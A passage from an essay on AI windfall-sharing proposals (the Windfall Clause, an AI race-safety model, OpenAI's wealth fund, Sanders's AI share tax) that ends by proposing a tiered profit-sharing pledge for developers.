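A firm that signs alone may struggle to raise money, because investors would rather own a rival that keeps all its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the firm pay its donation in shares and give new investors preferred shares, whose owners are paid first. The firm could then still raise money, but only by putting each new group of investors ahead of the public. They concede that the project may not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably creates bad incentives.

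Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, argue that the pledge could instead make competition safer, and that firms would then want to sign out of self-interest. They adapt an earlier model of a race to build transformative AI. Each firm has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so the firm with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing.

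How much safety the leader chooses depends on its lead and on how much firms hate losing. The model measures the second with a number called enmity, e, which is 0 if a rival's victory is as good as one's own and 1 if it is as bad as a disaster. When firms know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses

safety = lead / e, up to a maximum of 1.

A firm with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 chooses a safety of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. It would like to be more careful, but then its rival would overtake it.

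Now suppose the winner must donate a share t of its winnings. Firms dislike this too, but usually less than losing to a rival. Let d be how bad a donation seems, on the same scale. The rival now loses less by coming second, so enmity falls to

e × (1 − t) / (1 − t × d).

The next table applies these formulas to the same two firms, with d = 0.4. A payoff of 1 means winning safely and keeping everything.

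| Share the winner donates | Chance of avoiding disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Rival's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 43% | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 64% | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| 71% | 100% | 0.71 | 0.57 |

Both firms do better as the donation rises to 71%, because part of a safe prize is worth more than all of a prize that a disaster will probably destroy. But the firm in O'Keefe's example donates about 10% of its profit, which would hardly make the race safer. The pledge would need to be several times larger to have the effect Bova and colleagues describe.

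They also find that firms have more to gain from signing when the race is more dangerous, for example because more firms have entered it. To keep firms from waiting for each other, they propose that the contract take effect only once every competitor has signed, so a firm loses nothing by signing if another refuses.

In this model, firms that learn each other's capabilities often become more willing to sign, since the leader still faces the danger of disaster. The insurance argument would predict that the leader becomes less willing, because people lose interest in insurance after learning that they have won. The leader would want to weaken a strong pledge made earlier, but would rather keep it than have none.

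The exception is a leader so far ahead that it can be fully careful. In the example, a firm with a lead of 0.5 or more avoids disaster without any pledge, so signing would only cost it money. If it refused, the all-must-sign rule would cancel the pledge for everyone. The model also assumes that all firms see the danger and that no firm can earn a windfall without risking disaster. A firm that thinks its AI is already safe has no such reason to sign.

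### OpenAI's public wealth fund

OpenAI released its own proposal on 6 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). It includes a Public Wealth Fund that would give every US citizen, including those who own no shares, a stake in AI-driven growth. The fund could invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and its returns "could be distributed directly to citizens", as quoted in Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*.

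OpenAI left policymakers and AI companies to work out together who would put money into the fund, although the amount each citizen receives depends almost entirely on that. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the web page that accompanies the document, calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

Sam Altman has made a more definite suggestion elsewhere. Gardels reports that Altman would tax companies above a certain value at 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares. If the companies issued new shares to pay the tax and the fund never sold any, it would own about 22% of each company after ten years and half after 28. The public's stake would grow slowly, but a founder could not avoid the tax by waiting, and the payments would rise with the companies' value.

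A one-off gift would be much smaller. In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) described a Financial Times report that Altman was floating the idea of leading AI companies giving 5% of their equity to a US fund. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) put OpenAI's value at about $850 billion in June, which would have made a 5% stake worth about $42.5 billion. If the fund paid out 5% of that each year, each US resident would get about $6 a year.

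President Donald Trump has also discussed voluntary government stakes in AI companies. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that these would give the government a financial reason to help the companies grow. A 2% stake in a company worth $3 trillion would be worth $60 billion. A government that depended on such stakes might hesitate to pass a safety law that lowered their value, or to tax the same companies to pay for a floor. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) reported that the White House had released no details as of July.

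OpenAI has already transferred a different kind of large stake to the nonprofit that controls it, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation received 26% of the company in the 2025 restructuring, though later share sales may have reduced that percentage. If the company is worth $850 billion, a 26% stake is worth $221 billion. This appears to be the largest commitment any AI developer has made. It is more secure than a promise because the Foundation already owns the shares, and its value rises with the company's.

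But no citizen has a right to any of it, since the Foundation's board decides how to spend the money. Spending 5% of the stake each year would provide $11 billion, or about $1.35 for each person in the world. The Foundation can do more good by choosing a few causes, as other charities do, but people who wanted insurance against losing their income would have no claim on it.

### Half of the companies' stock

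The most ambitious plan before lawmakers is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in gross receipts from AI-related activities, including data centres and advanced robotics, according to The Trusted Professional, a publication for accountants. According to Sanders' office in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, companies with both AI and other businesses would have to separate them, and seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would manage the fund's shares. The commissioners could vote the shares to block decisions they thought harmed the public.

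Sanders's office expects the fund to pay out 5% of its value each year. A $7 trillion fund would pay out $350 billion a year, or about $1,030 for each US resident. The 5% gift that Altman reportedly floated would pay each resident about $100 a year if every company in Sanders's estimate took part.

A payment of $1,030 would raise a displaced person in the example society only from 20 to 21, still far from a floor of 50. Even if the fund one day collected half of the owners' income, equal payments to all 100 people would bring the displaced only to 40, because most of the money would go to people who have not lost anything. If the money went only to the displaced, 15% of the owners' income would bring them back to 50. Sanders's office says the fund could eventually guarantee everyone a decent standard of living, but only if the companies keep growing quickly.

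The payments would also fall if share prices fell. Sanders's office says the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses. The government would owe nobody money, but the fund would lose as much as the other shareholders. If prices halved, the yearly payment would drop to about $515, possibly in a year when displaced workers most needed help.

Opponents object that the government would be seizing private property. The American Action Forum, a think tank, calls the bill most likely an illegal taking in *The Daily Dish*. The US Constitution allows Congress to tax but requires it to pay compensation when it takes property for public use, and a court might have to decide whether a compulsory transfer of shares is a tax or a taking. The Congressional Research Service also expects that companies or their shareholders might challenge the bill. A cash tax on profits would be easier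 to defend, since companies already pay one.

Sanders argues on moral grounds that AI was built from humanity's knowledge and the creative work of millions of people. Like other contributors' claims, this argument weakens the owners' claim to all of AI's gains. But it supports a different plan from his, because much of that knowledge came from people outside the United States, and his fund would pay only people in America.

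Critics also worry about investment. Some policy analysts told The Center Square, a news service, that the bill would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive work offshore. In principle, a one-time tax on existing shares does not reduce the return on new investment. But investors may doubt that it will happen only once. If an investor saw a 1 in 5 chance that Congress would take half of the shares again, the expected payoff on new shares would fall by 10%. And if the tax also applied to companies that passed $200 million later, a start-up close to that figure would lose half of its stock by earning slightly more. The Windfall Clause avoids this problem because its higher rates apply only to additional profit.

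### What developers have bound themselves to

Few developers have promised any fixed amount. The Congressional Research Service describes policy frameworks from Anthropic and OpenAI as supporting broadly shared prosperity, but both documents mainly recommend what governments should do. Anthropic recommends wage insurance, for example, but this does not oblige the company to pay for it. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was staying out of a plan to donate shares to the government.

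When Google went public in 2004, it said it would give about 1% of its equity and profits to its charitable work, and O'Keefe and colleagues report that it followed through in 2005. That promise predates today's AI and was not meant to share a windfall. As of December 2026, neither Google nor Anthropic appears to have bound itself to share a set part of its AI profits, and no leading developer appears to have signed a Windfall Clause.

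Founders can also make personal pledges. The Giving Pledge, which Bill and Melinda Gates and Warren Buffett launched, asks billionaires to promise to give away more than half of their wealth, but nobody can enforce it. The Founders Pledge is binding, and entrepreneurs who sign it commit a percentage of what they receive when they sell their shares. It shows that people will sign an enforceable promise before they know whether they will be rich.

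Gifts that companies offer after a windfall depend on the politics of the moment. O'Keefe and colleagues describe how the mining company Union Minière made huge profits from uranium in the Belgian Congo during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, fearing criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars for social welfare. The governor declined because he did not want people to notice how large the profits had been.

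The table compares the plans as they stood in December 2026.

| Plan | Guaranteed floor | Grows with the gains | Whom it covers | Fixed and enforceable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | No | Yes, fastest if one firm earns most of the profit | Potentially anyone in the world | No known signatory among leading developers |
| OpenAI's wealth fund | No | Yes | US citizens | No, and nobody has agreed to fund it |
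| OpenAI Foundation's stake | No | Yes | Whomever its board chooses | Yes, as ownership of shares |
| Sanders's bill | No, but about $1,030 a year at first | Yes | Everyone in the United States | Only if Congress passes it |

All four plans would pay out more as AI companies became more valuable, and none would guarantee an income. Most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups, by contrast, wanted to set a minimum income first.

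Part of the reason is that a company can't guarantee everyone a minimum income. The cost of that guarantee has no upper limit, and only a government that can raise taxes can make it credibly. A company can promise a share of its own profits and say who will be paid first.

### A principle a developer could adopt

A developer that wanted to act on the evidence could therefore commit to the following:

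1. Each year it pays 10% of its pre-tax profit between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 30% of its profit between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that.
2. The money raises the lowest incomes in the world first, as far as it will go.
3. The developer may subtract any new tax on its AI profits that pays for a national floor, up to half of what it owes.
4. It gives an independent trust the right to these payments now, in the form of non-voting shares. The company appoints none of the trustees, and only two-thirds of them, with a court's approval, can reduce the payments.

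0.1% of world output is more than $100 billion a year, so neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would owe anything yet. The rates use the Windfall Clause's brackets but start higher, so that the total depends less on whether one firm or several earn the profits. Five firms that each earned 1% of world output would owe ten times as much as under the original rates.

Once the size of the fund is settled, giving a dollar to a richer person instead of a poorer one does nothing for incentives. Under the two main theories, Rawls's chooser and a Harsanyi chooser with logarithmic utility would therefore both pay the poorest first.

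Suppose that in O'Keefe's world of $268 trillion and 10 billion people, 1 billion live on $1,000 a year, 3 billion live on $4,000 and everyone else has more than $12,000. The next table compares the effects of the proposed principle with those of the Windfall Clause if its money were split equally among everyone.

| Firm's yearly profit | Clause pays in total | Lowest income under the Clause | Principle pays in total | Lowest income under the principle |
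|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.68 trillion (1% of world output) | $24 billion | $1,002 | $241 billion | $1,241 |
| $5 trillion (1.9%) | $488 billion | $1,049 | $937 billion | $1,937 |
| $26.8 trillion (10%) | $4.8 trillion | $1,485 | $7.5 trillion | $5,119 |
| $80.4 trillion (30%) | $31.6 trillion | $4,165 | $34.3 trillion | $11,820 |

In O'Keefe's example, the firm keeps 81% of its profit and the poorest billion people nearly double their incomes. Most of that increase comes from giving the money to the poorest first rather than from the higher rates, since the Clause's own $488 billion would raise the lowest income to $1,488 if distributed this way. In the last row, the lowest income is 44% of average output per person, close to the share under the Floor rule in the example society.

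The third commitment is meant to help the translator. Suppose the United States taxes the firm's AI profits to raise $600 billion, enough to replace the $30,000 that each of 20 million displaced workers has lost. The firm subtracts $469 billion, half of what it owes the trust, and pays the other half, which can raise the lowest income in the world to $1,469. Altogether it pays about 21% of its profit.

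### Where the principle is weakest

The plan does not guarantee the income floor it pays for. If the firm's profit fell from $5 trillion to $2.68 trillion, the lowest income would drop from $1,937 to $1,241 within a year. The trust could soften this by saving in good years, but the floor would be lower in those years. It would be worse if AI displaced millions of people but competition passed the gains to customers as lower prices, so that no firm earned a windfall. The developer would then owe nothing, and the displaced would have to rely on support funded by ordinary taxes.

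A displaced American on $20,000 a year would receive nothing from the trust, because billions of people are poorer. She depends on Congress to pass the tax, and the principle only makes that tax cheaper for the firm. The developer could reserve part of the money for its own country, but every dollar it reserved would lower the worldwide floor.

The pledge would also cost investors something today, even though the developer will probably never pay. Suppose a developer has a 5% chance of earning $5 trillion a year and otherwise earns $50 billion. Most of its expected profit comes from the unlikely case, so the pledge takes about 16% of expected profit. A rival without the pledge could raise money on better terms. The developer could halve its pledged rates until its main rivals signed, which would cut the expected cost to about 8%. But a single rival could then keep the worldwide payment at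 half for years by refusing to sign.

The people the rule affects would not have chosen it either. A developer that already knows it is among the leaders would set its own rates, and it would have a strong incentive to set them low. The rates above are only a judgement about how much a firm could pay without losing its investors, and no experiment has tested them. A vote or a citizens' assembly could set them with more authority, but the firm would have to agree to follow the result before seeing it.

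Finally, the trust would have to collect from one of the most powerful companies in the world and send most of the money abroad. The company's own government would be best able to enforce the contract, but its voters would gain more if the money stayed at home. If that government also held shares in the company, it would earn more whenever the trust lost in court.
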